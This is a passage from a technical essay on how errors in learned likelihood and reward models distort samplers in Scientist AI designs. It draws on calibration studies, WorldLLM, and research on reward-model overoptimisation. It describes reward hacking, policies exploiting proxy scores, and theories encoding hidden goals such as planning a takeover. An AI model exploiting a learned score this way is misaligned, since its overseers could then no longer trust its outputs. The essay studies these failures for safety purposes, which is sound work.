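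The mean of a noisy estimate's logarithm is lower than the logarithm of its mean. If a likelihood estimate is unbiased with Gaussian log-noise of variance $s^2$, the GFlowNet therefore multiplies the theory's correct weight by $e^{-s^2/2}$. Of two equally good theories, one with $s = 1$ and the other with $s = 2$, the sampler draws the first about four and a half times as often. With a loss on log-scores, otherwise harmless noise thus systematically penalizes theories that are hard to score. If the noise instead has mean zero on the log scale, the GFlowNet samples the exact posterior and the pseudo-marginal method does not.

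Developers can reduce this penalty by averaging several estimates before taking the logarithm. Zhang and colleagues proposed representing the flow through each construction step by a distribution instead of a single number. The sampler then chooses its steps according to the mean of that distribution. Both approaches address only noise that varies between repetitions.

A trained likelihood network with fixed weights and no internal randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so its error on a given theory is constant, and repeating the estimate doesn't average it away. The network's errors might still average to zero across all theories, since training tends to remove an overall bias. But the pseudo-marginal result requires the estimate for each theory to be right on average, and the million-theory sampler froze under the assumption that errors average to zero across theories.

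Frazier and colleagues describe one source of such errors, called extrapolation bias. A network that learns from simulations is trained on data from across the prior, and it has to extrapolate if the real observations look unlike most of the simulated ones. A theory sampler scores every theory on the same real dataset, so the estimator may extrapolate for all of them. Any error common to all theories cancels through $M$, leaving only the part that differs between theories.

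Systematic errors may also be easier for a GFlowNet to find than random ones. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues explain that a GFlowNet generalises by using regularities in the scores to guess where unvisited high-scoring theories lie. An isolated random error is not part of a regularity, so the sampler can find it only by chance. If the estimator overrates every theory with a certain feature, such as a hidden cause that rarely occurred in its training data, a few visits would be enough for the sampler to learn to propose other theories with that feature.

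## Whether the estimator tends to underrate or overrate theories

A GFlowNet finds overrated theories fastest when the estimator's errors follow a pattern. In the 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and his co-authors predict one such pattern, in which theories that take a lot of computation to use score too low. An estimator that only underrates theories can still do harm, even though it inflates no scores. Only the differences between errors affect the draws, so underrating the best theory does as much harm as overrating all its rivals by the same amount.

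### The argument that costly theories score too low

The argument starts from limits on the inference machine's size, training time and computation per answer. These limits make its answers approximate, and least accurate for theories whose consequences take the most work to derive. Bengio and colleagues add that such theories are often highly detailed, and that a detailed theory puts high probability on only a few configurations of the observed variables. The machine has to find those configurations to score the theory correctly. With too little computation, it misses them and returns a likelihood that is too low. The sampler then draws the theory less often than it should, and a theory that approximates well and needs less computation takes its place.

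Their example is quantum mechanics, whose equations are short and can be simulated to make predictions about a very small system. For a large molecule, the inference machine can't do this accurately, so the equations get a poor likelihood. Chemical theories score better because they are much easier to compute with, though less general. Biological concepts overtake chemistry in the same way for a cell or an organism. On this view, science has chemistry and biology in addition to quantum physics because computation is limited.

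Bengio and colleagues regard this as acceptable and partly useful, because if the same limited network has to answer the questions, it will answer them better with a theory it can use than with a truer one it can't. They add that such approximate theories might be valid only within specific domains, so the choice of theory should depend on context. But the preference for chemistry is still a shift away from the exact posterior, caused by score error.

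### When the argument holds

A network with limited computation blurs a theory's predictions, so it underrates the theory when it is right and overrates it when it is wrong. Suppose an experiment has 1,024 possible outcomes. A theory gives 99% probability to one of them and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the others, but the network lacks the computation to find the favoured outcome, so it gives every outcome a probability of 1/1,024. If the theory is right and the favoured outcome occurs, the network underrates the theory by 6.9 nats, as the argument predicts. If another outcome occurs, the theory's true log-likelihood is −11.5 but the network estimates −6.9, overrating the theory by 4.6 nats.

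This can be made general. Let $P_T$ be the probabilities that theory $T$ really gives to the possible datasets, $\hat{P}_T$ the network's version of them, and $P^*$ the probabilities with which the world actually produces datasets. If the network's probabilities sum to one, the average score error over datasets from the world is

$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim P^*}[\varepsilon(T)] = \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_T) - \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, \hat{P}_T)$$

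For the true theory the first term is zero, so the average error is negative or zero. The 2025 argument is therefore right about true theories, and the amount of computation they require affects only how much the estimator underrates them. For a false theory, the average error is positive whenever the network's version of the theory is closer to reality than the theory itself.

This overrating does little damage in the example, because the false theory scores like a blind guess, and a theory that assigns equal probability to all 1,024 outcomes has a shorter description. It matters more when one part of a theory is accurate and easy to compute and another part is false and hard to compute. Suppose we extend a good theory of wet lawns with a ten-bit clause whose consequences for the data are too hard to compute. Exact scoring would discard the combination if the clause contradicted the data.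 A network that can't compute those consequences may score the combination like the lawn theory alone, so the combination keeps 1/1,024 of that theory's weight. There are up to 1,024 such clauses, so together the combinations could carry as much weight as the lawn theory itself.

Bengio and colleagues use the underrating argument to address the worry that the posterior might include theories that explain the data but also contain extra clauses encoding hidden goals. They expect two penalties for such theories. The extra length lowers the prior, and the additional inference, such as planning a takeover, uses compute that the network needs for accurate predictions. The second penalty applies only if the network carries out that inference while it scores the data. If the hidden goals make no difference to the observed data and the network skips them, the theory is penalized only for its length.

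Some estimators sample the unstated variables instead of relying on a trained network, and the underrating argument describes their typical behavior well. Suppose a theory has 50 unstated yes-or-no variables, every setting is equally likely, and the data can occur under only one setting. The true likelihood is $2^{-50}$, or −34.7 nats. An estimator that tries 1,000 random settings will include the right one only about once in a trillion runs, and otherwise it will return zero. When it does find the right setting, it returns 1/1,000, which is too high by almost 28 nats. The estimate is therefore right on average but nearly always far too low. Scoring the theory again with fresh random draws would almost certainly remove the overestimate. But if developers fix the draws so that each theory always gets the same score, a sampler that could search a trillion such theories would find about one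 whose draws included the right setting, and that theory would stay overrated.

### An estimator that can never overrate

Developers can build an estimator that provably never scores a theory too high. The standard construction is the variational lower bound, which statisticians also call the evidence lower bound. Choose any probability distribution $r(z)$ over the unstated variables that is positive wherever the data are possible. Multiplying and dividing each term of the likelihood by $r(z)$ gives

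$$\ln P(D \mid T) = \ln \sum_z r(z)\,\frac{P(D, z \mid T)}{r(z)} \;\geq\; \sum_z r(z) \ln \frac{P(D, z \mid T)}{r(z)}$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The difference between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, P(z \mid D, T))$, which measures how far the guess $r$ is from the correct distribution of the unstated variables given the data. With the right-hand side as the estimate, $\varepsilon(T)$ is minus this KL divergence, so $\varepsilon(T)$ is never positive.

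Suppose the only unstated variable is whether the sprinkler's timer worked. The data have joint probability 0.1 with a faulty timer and 0.3 with a working one, so the likelihood is 0.4 and the log-likelihood is −0.92 nats. If $r$ gives each case probability 1/2, the bound is −1.06 nats. If $r$ gives the faulty case 1/4 and the working case 3/4, which are the correct probabilities given the data, the joint probability divided by $r$'s probability is 0.4 in both cases and the bound is exact.

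Usually a neural network supplies $r$, and training pushes the bound upwards. The bound is looser for theories whose unstated variables are harder to infer, so the estimator underrates these theories more and systematically favours those whose unstated variables are easy to infer.

An estimator that underrates every theory can still reverse a ranking if it underrates some more than others. Suppose the true theory has a log-likelihood of −5000 and a bound of −5100, while a rival with the same prior has a log-likelihood of −5060 and a bound of −5061. The estimator underrates the true theory by 100 nats and the rival by only 1, so the rival leads by 39 nats when it should trail by 60. A perfect sampler will then draw the true theory about once in $10^{17}$ draws.

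The rival's real log-likelihood is at least −5061, because a lower bound can't exceed the truth. The best theory's bound is 100 nats below its real log-likelihood, so any theory that overtakes it at equal priors must have a real log-likelihood less than 100 nats below the best theory's. The winner will therefore fit reasonably well, even if it wins only because its bound is tighter. This guarantee requires exact values of $P(D, z \mid T)$ for the settings that $r$ proposes. If a second network estimates those too, its errors can have either sign and the guarantee is lost.

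### Probabilities that must sum to one

A different guarantee limits overrating without bounding the individual likelihoods, under two conditions. For every theory, the estimated probabilities of all possible datasets must sum to at most one, and developers must fix the estimator before it has any contact with the data it will score. A language model that reads a theory and then assigns probabilities to the data token by token meets the first condition because its next-token probabilities sum to one at every step.

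Add up the estimated scores of all theories, each weighted by its prior:

$$\hat{S}(D) = \sum_T P(T)\,\hat{P}(D \mid T)$$

Now compare this total with $P^*(D)$, the probability with which the world really produces the dataset. Averaging the ratio over datasets that the world might produce cancels $P^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim P^*}\!\left[\frac{\hat{S}(D)}{P^*(D)}\right] = \sum_{D:\,P^*(D) > 0} \hat{S}(D) \;\leq\; \sum_T P(T) \sum_D \hat{P}(D \mid T) \;\leq\; 1$$

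By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most one reaches $c$ or more with probability at most $1/c$. The chance that the estimated scores add up to more than $c$ times the true probability of the data is therefore at most $1/c$. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity with an average of at most one an e-value, and treat a large one as evidence against the hypothesis used to compute the average.

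This excludes the slow accumulation of errors that let theory B overtake theory A. In that example, errors raised B's estimated log-likelihood from −5040 to −4940, and adding its log prior gave a score of about −4961. If A describes the world exactly, the true log-probability of the data is −5000, which is 39 nats below B's score. Under the two conditions, the chance of this is at most one in $10^{17}$, because an estimator fixed in advance, however wrong it is about B, can't consistently predict the data better than the true probabilities do. If the estimator scores A correctly, B can overtake A only if B's estimated likelihood exceeds A's by more than the ten-bit difference in their priors, and the chance of that is at most one in 1,024.

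The guarantee is weaker when many rivals compete with the true theory. The true theory's score is its likelihood times its prior, so a theory with a 20-bit description starts 13.9 nats below the ceiling that the guarantee sets. Many overrated rivals can therefore have a combined score above the true theory's without violating the guarantee. With exact scores, their likelihoods would fall further behind with every observation, but with an estimator that blurs the differences between theories, they may never fall behind. The guarantee also doesn't help when the estimator underrates the true theory. In the example with the lower bounds, both estimates stay under the ceiling and the wrong theory still wins.

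### Training on the data, and scores that don't sum to one

If the network has trained on the data, it may give them a probability near one, and the calculation above fails because $\hat{P}$ depends on $D$. A different network could have memorised each dataset, so the sum over datasets has no upper bound.

In the example of the 1,000 coin tosses, a theory that listed all the results gained nothing, because the list added one bit of description for each toss. If the network's weights store the results instead, a theory doesn't need to list them. Memorisation that raised every theory's likelihood equally would cancel out, but some theories may trigger the recall better than others. Suppose a theory adds 100 bits that name the book in which the tosses appeared, and the network then reproduces them. The extra length lowers the theory's score by 69 nats and the recall raises it by up to 693, so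 the theory beats the plain fair-coin theory by up to about 624 nats, even though the addition explains nothing about coins.

Both Scientist AI designs are vulnerable to this. In the 2025 version, the inference machine can train partly on real data, and theories that fit that data will also generate synthetic examples that resemble it. In the 2026 version, the Predictor trains on the dataset directly. Scoring each batch of data before training on it would preserve the guarantee, but a language model already trained on most of the published scientific record can't meet that condition for any dataset in the record.

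The guarantee also doesn't apply if the estimator's outputs aren't probabilities over datasets. Suppose developers ask a language model to judge, on a scale from zero to one, how well a theory accounts for an observation. Take 10,000 fair coin tosses and a theory that whatever happens was meant to happen. A lenient judge might give each result 0.9, whether it is heads or tails. The theory then has an estimated log-likelihood of −1,054, compared with −6,931 for the correct theory. If the judge's outputs for heads and tails had to sum to one, it could give at most 0.5 to both. The Predictor in the 2026 design would meet this condition if its answers were perfectly consistent. To the extent that it can assign 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, it can overrate theories in the same way.

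Methods that researchers already use in science can also estimate likelihoods that don't sum to one. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested one such method, neural ratio estimation, along with several alternatives. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell matching pairs of parameters and data from pairs shuffled at random. The classifier's output converts into an estimate of the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the data. This estimate is exact if the classifier is optimal, but training doesn't force an imperfect classifier's estimated likelihoods to sum to one.

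### Credit for what the network already contains

Even an estimator that satisfies both conditions can score a theory using information that the theory doesn't include. Suppose the data are 100 dated mornings of wet or dry grass, and the theory is that garden spirits water the lawn whenever they like. This theory gives each result a probability of one half, so the log-likelihood of the data is −69.3 nats. A network trained on text about weather may still predict wet mornings in November and dry ones in July when given this theory. If it gives probability 0.8 to the actual result on 80 mornings and 0.2 on the other 20, the estimated log-likelihood is −50 nats. The estimate is 19 nats too high because it includes the network's information about the seasons.

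This is consistent with the guarantee, because the estimate doesn't exceed the true probability of the data. In the formula for the average error, the network's version of the theory is closer to reality than the theory is. A network that ignored the theory's text would give every theory the same likelihood, and the sampler would then draw theories from the prior.

Partial neglect is more of a problem, since the sampler can learn which wordings help the network most. A text that mentions November, or asks for a prediction in the style of a meteorologist, may raise the likelihood without containing any claim that the data could confirm. The sampler would then be reporting a prompt that improves the network's predictions as if it were a theory. This would be fine for forecasting, but it would mislead anyone who reads the theories to learn how lawns get wet.

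### Tests on scientific simulators

The largest body of evidence on learned likelihoods comes from simulation-based inference, where the competing theories are usually different parameter settings of one simulator, such as the rates at which predators and prey reproduce. Researchers can test the estimated posterior because the simulator can produce any number of examples with known parameters. They repeatedly draw parameters from the prior, simulate data, and use the estimated posterior to compute a region that should contain the true parameters with, say, 90% probability. If the region contains them less than 90% of the time, the posterior is overconfident.

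An overconfident posterior, in this sense, gives the true parameters too little weight relative to others. The estimator can cause this by underrating the true parameters, overrating others, or both, so overconfidence doesn't imply overrating. A coverage test measures the effects of differences between score errors, so it doesn't reveal the sign of any single error.

Hermans and colleagues ran such tests on seven problems, including a queueing model, an epidemic on a grid, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They trained estimators on between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For methods that learn one network for all possible data, they trained five networks per setting and checked the regions on at least 5,000 unseen examples. For methods that start over with each dataset, they repeated the whole procedure on 300 datasets, which took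 about 2,800 days of processor time for an average method. Every method gave overconfident posteriors on at least one problem, including sequential neural likelihood, which trains a network to estimate the likelihood and passes its output to a Markov chain sampler. Overconfidence was worse with small simulation budgets, but large ones didn't reliably remove it. Because the simulators generated the test data themselves, these failures came entirely from computation, not from a wrong model of the world.

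The sequential methods are the most relevant to a Scientist AI, because both choose training data according to their current estimates. These methods simulate, fit a posterior, and then simulate again with parameters that the posterior favours. Hermans and colleagues suggest that if an early posterior wrongly excludes some parameters, later rounds won't simulate them, so the network gets no examples that would correct it and the overconfidence grows. They did not test this possible explanation separately. A world model that supplies the inference machine's synthetic data could similarly generate too few training examples for an underrated theory.

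In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) argues that overconfidence and underconfidence have very different consequences. An overconfident posterior can lead scientists to reject a correct model, while an underconfident one can only fail to reject a wrong model. He therefore developed a training method called balancing, and describes its results as often close to calibrated or underconfident. The thesis treats overconfidence as a fault that training can reduce, so the direction of the error isn't inherent to neural networks.

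Errors were smaller in more recent tests on standard problems. In *OneFlowSBI*, Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026) trained one network to estimate a simulator's posterior and likelihood, among other quantities. With at most 30,000 simulations and 1,000 test cases on each of ten benchmark problems, the posterior was close to correct on eight, slightly overconfident on one and clearly overconfident on another. They also checked the learned likelihood by comparing its predicted ranges for the data with simulated results. It was well calibrated on seven problems and too cautious on two, a predator-prey model and an epidemic model. On the tenth, which hides the informative measurements among irrelevant ones, it was overconfident for some outputs and too cautious for others. The same network architecture can thus err in either direction, depending on the problem and on which measurement it is predicting.

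*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) is closer to theory sampling, since it infers a model's form along with its parameters. It tested calibration only for the parameters, on 200 test cases from a damped oscillator, after training on 5,000 simulations. The posteriors were mildly overconfident. In cosmology, *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes such methods as generally prone to overconfidence, based on earlier work by Hermans and colleagues, and corrects its own estimates after training.

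These results probably understate the danger for a theory sampler. All of the coverage tests average over data drawn from the simulator, whereas a theory sampler scores every theory on one real dataset. Most of the tests also involve only a few parameters. A test with 1,000 cases is very unlikely to detect an error that affects one theory in a million.

Checks that use only the learned model are weaker still, because they can't detect an error that affects both the predictions and the test data. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) showed this by deliberately damaging a learned likelihood. The method builds the likelihood from ratios between the distributions of different processes, and the experiment replaced each ratio with a mixture of 95% of itself and 5% of the other. The damaged model's predictions agreed with data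 simulated from that model but not with data from the original simulator, and the difference in the tail was large enough to change the p-values for a discovery.

### Learned scores for whole models

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, measured score errors for entire models, which is closer to what a theory sampler needs. The score is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a model averaged over all its possible parameters. They compared the networks' estimates with exact values where these exist and otherwise with estimates from bridge sampling, a slow method that they treat as highly accurate.

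Some of the networks estimated the posterior over a model's parameters $\theta$ first. Bayes' rule then gives the marginal likelihood of data $y$ under model $M$:

$$P(y \mid M) = \frac{P(\theta \mid M)\,P(y \mid \theta, M)}{P(\theta \mid y, M)}$$

This holds for any $\theta$, so in practice one puts the network's posterior in the denominator and averages the logarithm over several draws from it. If the likelihood in the numerator is exact, this average is again the variational lower bound, with the parameters as the unstated variables, so one would expect it to be too low. In real data from 17 people who had to tell words from non-words, the estimates were substantially below the bridge-sampling values for both models of the decision process. They were also too low for 15 countries' air passenger traffic under all four models tested.

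Kucharský and colleagues largely removed this error with self-consistency training. The right-hand side of the equation must be the same for every $\theta$, so the training penalises variation in the estimate. It needs no known answers and works on the real data. When they used exact likelihoods and trained on all 17 participants' data, the estimates matched bridge sampling almost perfectly. Estimates for participants left out of this training improved but stayed somewhat off.

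The likelihood itself is usually unavailable in a Scientist AI, so a network would have to estimate it too. When Kucharský and colleagues tried this, their likelihood networks underestimated the marginal likelihoods of the same 17 participants. Self-consistency training did not help, and its benefits in simulated examples were inconsistent. When both quantities come from networks, they can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, so a low penalty no longer implies a correct answer.

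Other networks learned to output the marginal likelihood or the models' probabilities directly, without estimating the parameters, which is the simplest way to score a theory. In a simple Gaussian example, they worked on data like their training data but became inaccurate when the data shifted away from it. On the word task they performed at chance level even on simulated data of the kind they had trained on, so Kucharský and colleagues left them out of the real-data comparison. They point out that shifts away from the training data are hard to avoid when comparing models, because at least some of the candidates will fit badly, and for those the real data lie outside what the network has trained on.

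Together, these experiments support the view that underrating is the common error when the estimate has the form of a lower bound. They give much less reason to expect underrating from a network that outputs a score directly. How much the underrating distorted the choice between models on the real data depends on how much it varied between them.

### Language models that score written theories

Unlike these simulators, the system in *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) has to interpret theories written in ordinary language. It uses a small language model, Phi-3-mini, in two roles. As the Scientist, the model writes hypotheses about a simple text-based game. As the Statistician, it reads those hypotheses in its prompt and assigns probabilities to what happens next. The hypotheses' score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the observed events. A third component, the Experimenter,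 plays the game and collects events, in some versions by seeking out those that the Statistician predicts badly.

At each of 400 iterations, the Scientist makes five proposals based on the 150 latest events. The system applies a Metropolis rule to each one, always accepting a proposal that scores better than the current hypothesis and accepting a worse one with a probability equal to the ratio of their likelihoods. The prior is uniform, so longer hypotheses are not penalized. This comes close to a theory sampler with a learned likelihood, though it searches by proposing and rejecting hypotheses, and a run of 2,000 proposals optimizes against the estimator far less than training a network on its scores would.

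The hypotheses raised the probability of held-out events of every type when a hard-coded policy collected the data. Levy and colleagues then measured how often the correct next event was among the Statistician's three most probable valid events. In the game, players can move onto objects, pick them up, grow plants by watering seeds, and grow animals by feeding them. The table shows the share of correct predictions when the Experimenter collected events in the same proportions as the test set. The last two columns show the results after Levy and colleagues reworded the game's messages.

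| Event | No hypotheses | With hypotheses | No hypotheses, new wording | With hypotheses, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving onto an object | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Picking up one object | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Picking up a second object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing a plant | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing a small animal | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Growing a large animal | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |

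The rules of the game were the same in both versions, so a hypothesis that described how plants grow should have kept much of its value. Only moving improved under the new wording. Levy and colleagues attribute this partly to the hypotheses, which often copied example events in the original wording. They suggest that a more capable Scientist model and a preference for short hypotheses might produce more abstract ones.

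For an event in which a plant grows, the hypotheses also raised the probability of every possible next event in the game, including the wrong ones, though the correct event remained the most probable. Since the model's probabilities over all texts must sum to one, the gain must have come from texts that don't describe a valid next event. The Statistician probably learned from the hypotheses what the game's messages look like. If so, much of their score came from showing the format, just as the garden-spirits theory's score came from the network's information about the seasons. By contrast, training the Statistician directly on the events raised the probability of the correct event and lowered the probabilities of the others.

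Two problems are mixed together here. Copying events into a hypothesis is ordinary overfitting, and a prior that penalized length would discourage it. Rewarding a hypothesis for making the format clear is an error in the score, because the hypothesis gets credit for something other than its claims about the game. Levy and colleagues don't separate the two, and they say they want theories that improve the model's predictions rather than correct theories. By that standard the system works, at least while the wording stays the same. They tested only one small model on a simple game, and the mixture could be different with a stronger model in a richer environment.

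In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a language model proposes theories but does not score them. Each theory is a set of equations or a simulation with stated priors for its parameters, and conventional algorithms compute its marginal likelihood by sampling or by a standard approximation. The language model's knowledge of chemistry can influence which rate laws it suggests, but the score depends only on what the equations predict.

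This removes the prompt effect and the memorisation effect from the likelihood, but it doesn't ensure a correct theory. In one test, Murphy's agent had to discover how the rate of a chemical reaction depends on seven inputs. After 15 experiments it recovered the Michaelis–Menten law, a standard equation for enzymes, with an error of 0.002 against a pass mark of 0.05. On another problem, where the true rate follows a simple power of the concentration, it settled on a saturating curve and failed with an error of 0.115. The approach also works only for theories that a computer can simulate, which rules out most theories that people would write in plain language. A Scientist AI that reasons about politics or human intentions would have no such simulation and would need a learned estimator for much of its scoring.

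## Reward models: optimising against a fixed learned score

The best-studied learned scores come from reward models, networks that take a prompt and a response and return a number. Developers use them to train chatbots. They train the reward model on people's choices of the better of two responses, usually assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first, so reward scores are in nats, like log-likelihoods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust a language model, called the policy, to produce higher-scoring responses. A theory sampler solves the same kind of optimisation problem, with its prior as the starting model.

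### A network in place of the human judges

Testing whether a policy exploits its reward model requires knowing what people think of its responses, which takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its output, the gold score, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller networks, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. The outputs of the smaller networks are the proxy scores. Finally, they optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, keeping the proxy fixed, and tracked the gold score.

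They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights step by step toward higher proxy scores. In both cases the KL divergence from the starting policy measures how far the optimisation has gone. For best-of-n it is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score follows

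$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

with different fitted constants $a$ and $b$ for each method and each proxy. The gold score rises at first and later falls, while the proxy score continues to climb. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has vanished at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and vanishes about 2.7 times further out.

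Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start of optimisation, because its slope goes to infinity there. They kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten tries against a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer the proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred tries, it was an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average curves closely. At 30,000 tries, the gold score had recovered to 0.55 with an answer about potholes. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, so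 it is also an imperfect substitute for a person.

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. The constant $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons during training made no difference, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.

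A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less because it started from better responses, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, but the result fits the algebra of a perfect sampler, in which the shift toward overrated items depends on the scores and not on the size of the sampling network.

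Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, the usual safeguard against exploitation. At a given divergence, it raised the policy's proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty made the policy settle earlier, much like stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores to two main effects. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain, $\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$. This noise slows progress but can't make the expected gold score fall. They think the fall comes mostly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better from examples where that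 is true, then keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

The formula for reinforcement learning also implies a prediction that the paper did not test. If developers trained against $k$ proxies in turn, each for an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold gain would be $b\,d \ln k$ higher than with a single proxy. This assumes that the fitted constants are the same for each proxy and that the distances add up.

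These experiments used GPT-3-era models, and Gao and his co-authors warned that the laws might break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Later researchers found similar curves with other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same decline at high divergence in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

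### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. Their model has a large set of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the responses relevant. The developers have $M$ comparisons and allow the policy to move at most $K$ nats from its starting point. The gain in average gold reward then satisfies

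$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two limits. The one on divergence comes from a standard inequality, which here gives $\Delta \leq K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Intuitively, $K$ nats of divergence allow about as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ random draws.

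The amount of data limits the achievable reward because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data carry no information about other responses, so their expected reward stays at the average. About $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could at best choose the one with the highest reward, and the maximum of $2pM$ Gaussian variables is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above their mean.

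Aouad and his co-authors also show that a policy can come close to the bound. If the developers pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, they use all $M$ comparisons and learn the full ranking. Choosing the highest-ranked relevant response then gives a gain of the same form, with $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\ln(1 + 2pM)$. For large budgets the two bounds differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Noisy comparisons change the constants but not the form.

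The formula implies that the maximum gain grows very slowly with more data. If every response is relevant, 30,000 comparisons permit a gain of at most 4.7 standard deviations, and 300,000 permit at most 5.2. The researchers advise letting $K$ grow in step with $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify another 2.3 nats of divergence. Optimising less than this wastes data, and optimising further risks overoptimisation.

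To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded its highest average gold gain across optimisation strengths. Without label noise, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in these peaks. When they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of them, the line explained about 95% to 96%.

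The evidence for the square root is weaker than these percentages suggest. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as the square root, and slightly better with noisy labels. The tests clearly favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Lines in $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse in every case, so logarithmic growth of some kind is well supported in this range.

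In these experiments, the researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed starting model and did not train any policy. One of their methods, exponential tilting, gives each response a weight proportional to $e^{\beta \hat{r}}$, where $\hat{r}$ is its proxy score and $\beta$ sets the strength. A perfect theory sampler reweights its prior by the same rule, with the estimated log-likelihood as $\hat{r}$ and $\beta$ equal to one. The peaks under tilting followed the same law as under best-of-n, which suggests that sampling in proportion to an exponentiated score is still subject to the limit set by the data.

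The theorem concerns the best achievable gain and doesn't by itself explain why gold scores fall. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Its average over any policy's choices therefore equals the average gold reward, so optimising it further can't lower the expected gold reward. Gold scores fall when a proxy isn't calibrated in this sense. A likelihood estimator would be equally safe to optimise if its outputs were correct averages over everything it couldn't compute, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this for the rare theories that a sampler might find.

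Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar selection model to ask how much information a reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy whose outcome has the highest proxy reward. True rewards are independent across outcomes. In this model the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward has to be at least

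$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

$\text{Bern}(x)$ is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability $x$. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average reward that counts as safe, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward that results from maximising an arbitrary reward function. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the largest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any one chosen outcome. When $p_{\text{att}}$ is small, the proxy has to specify many safe outcomes, because any one of them will probably be out of reach. With $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, $V^\dagger$ at 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ at 0.01, the KL factor is 2.3 bits, but the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

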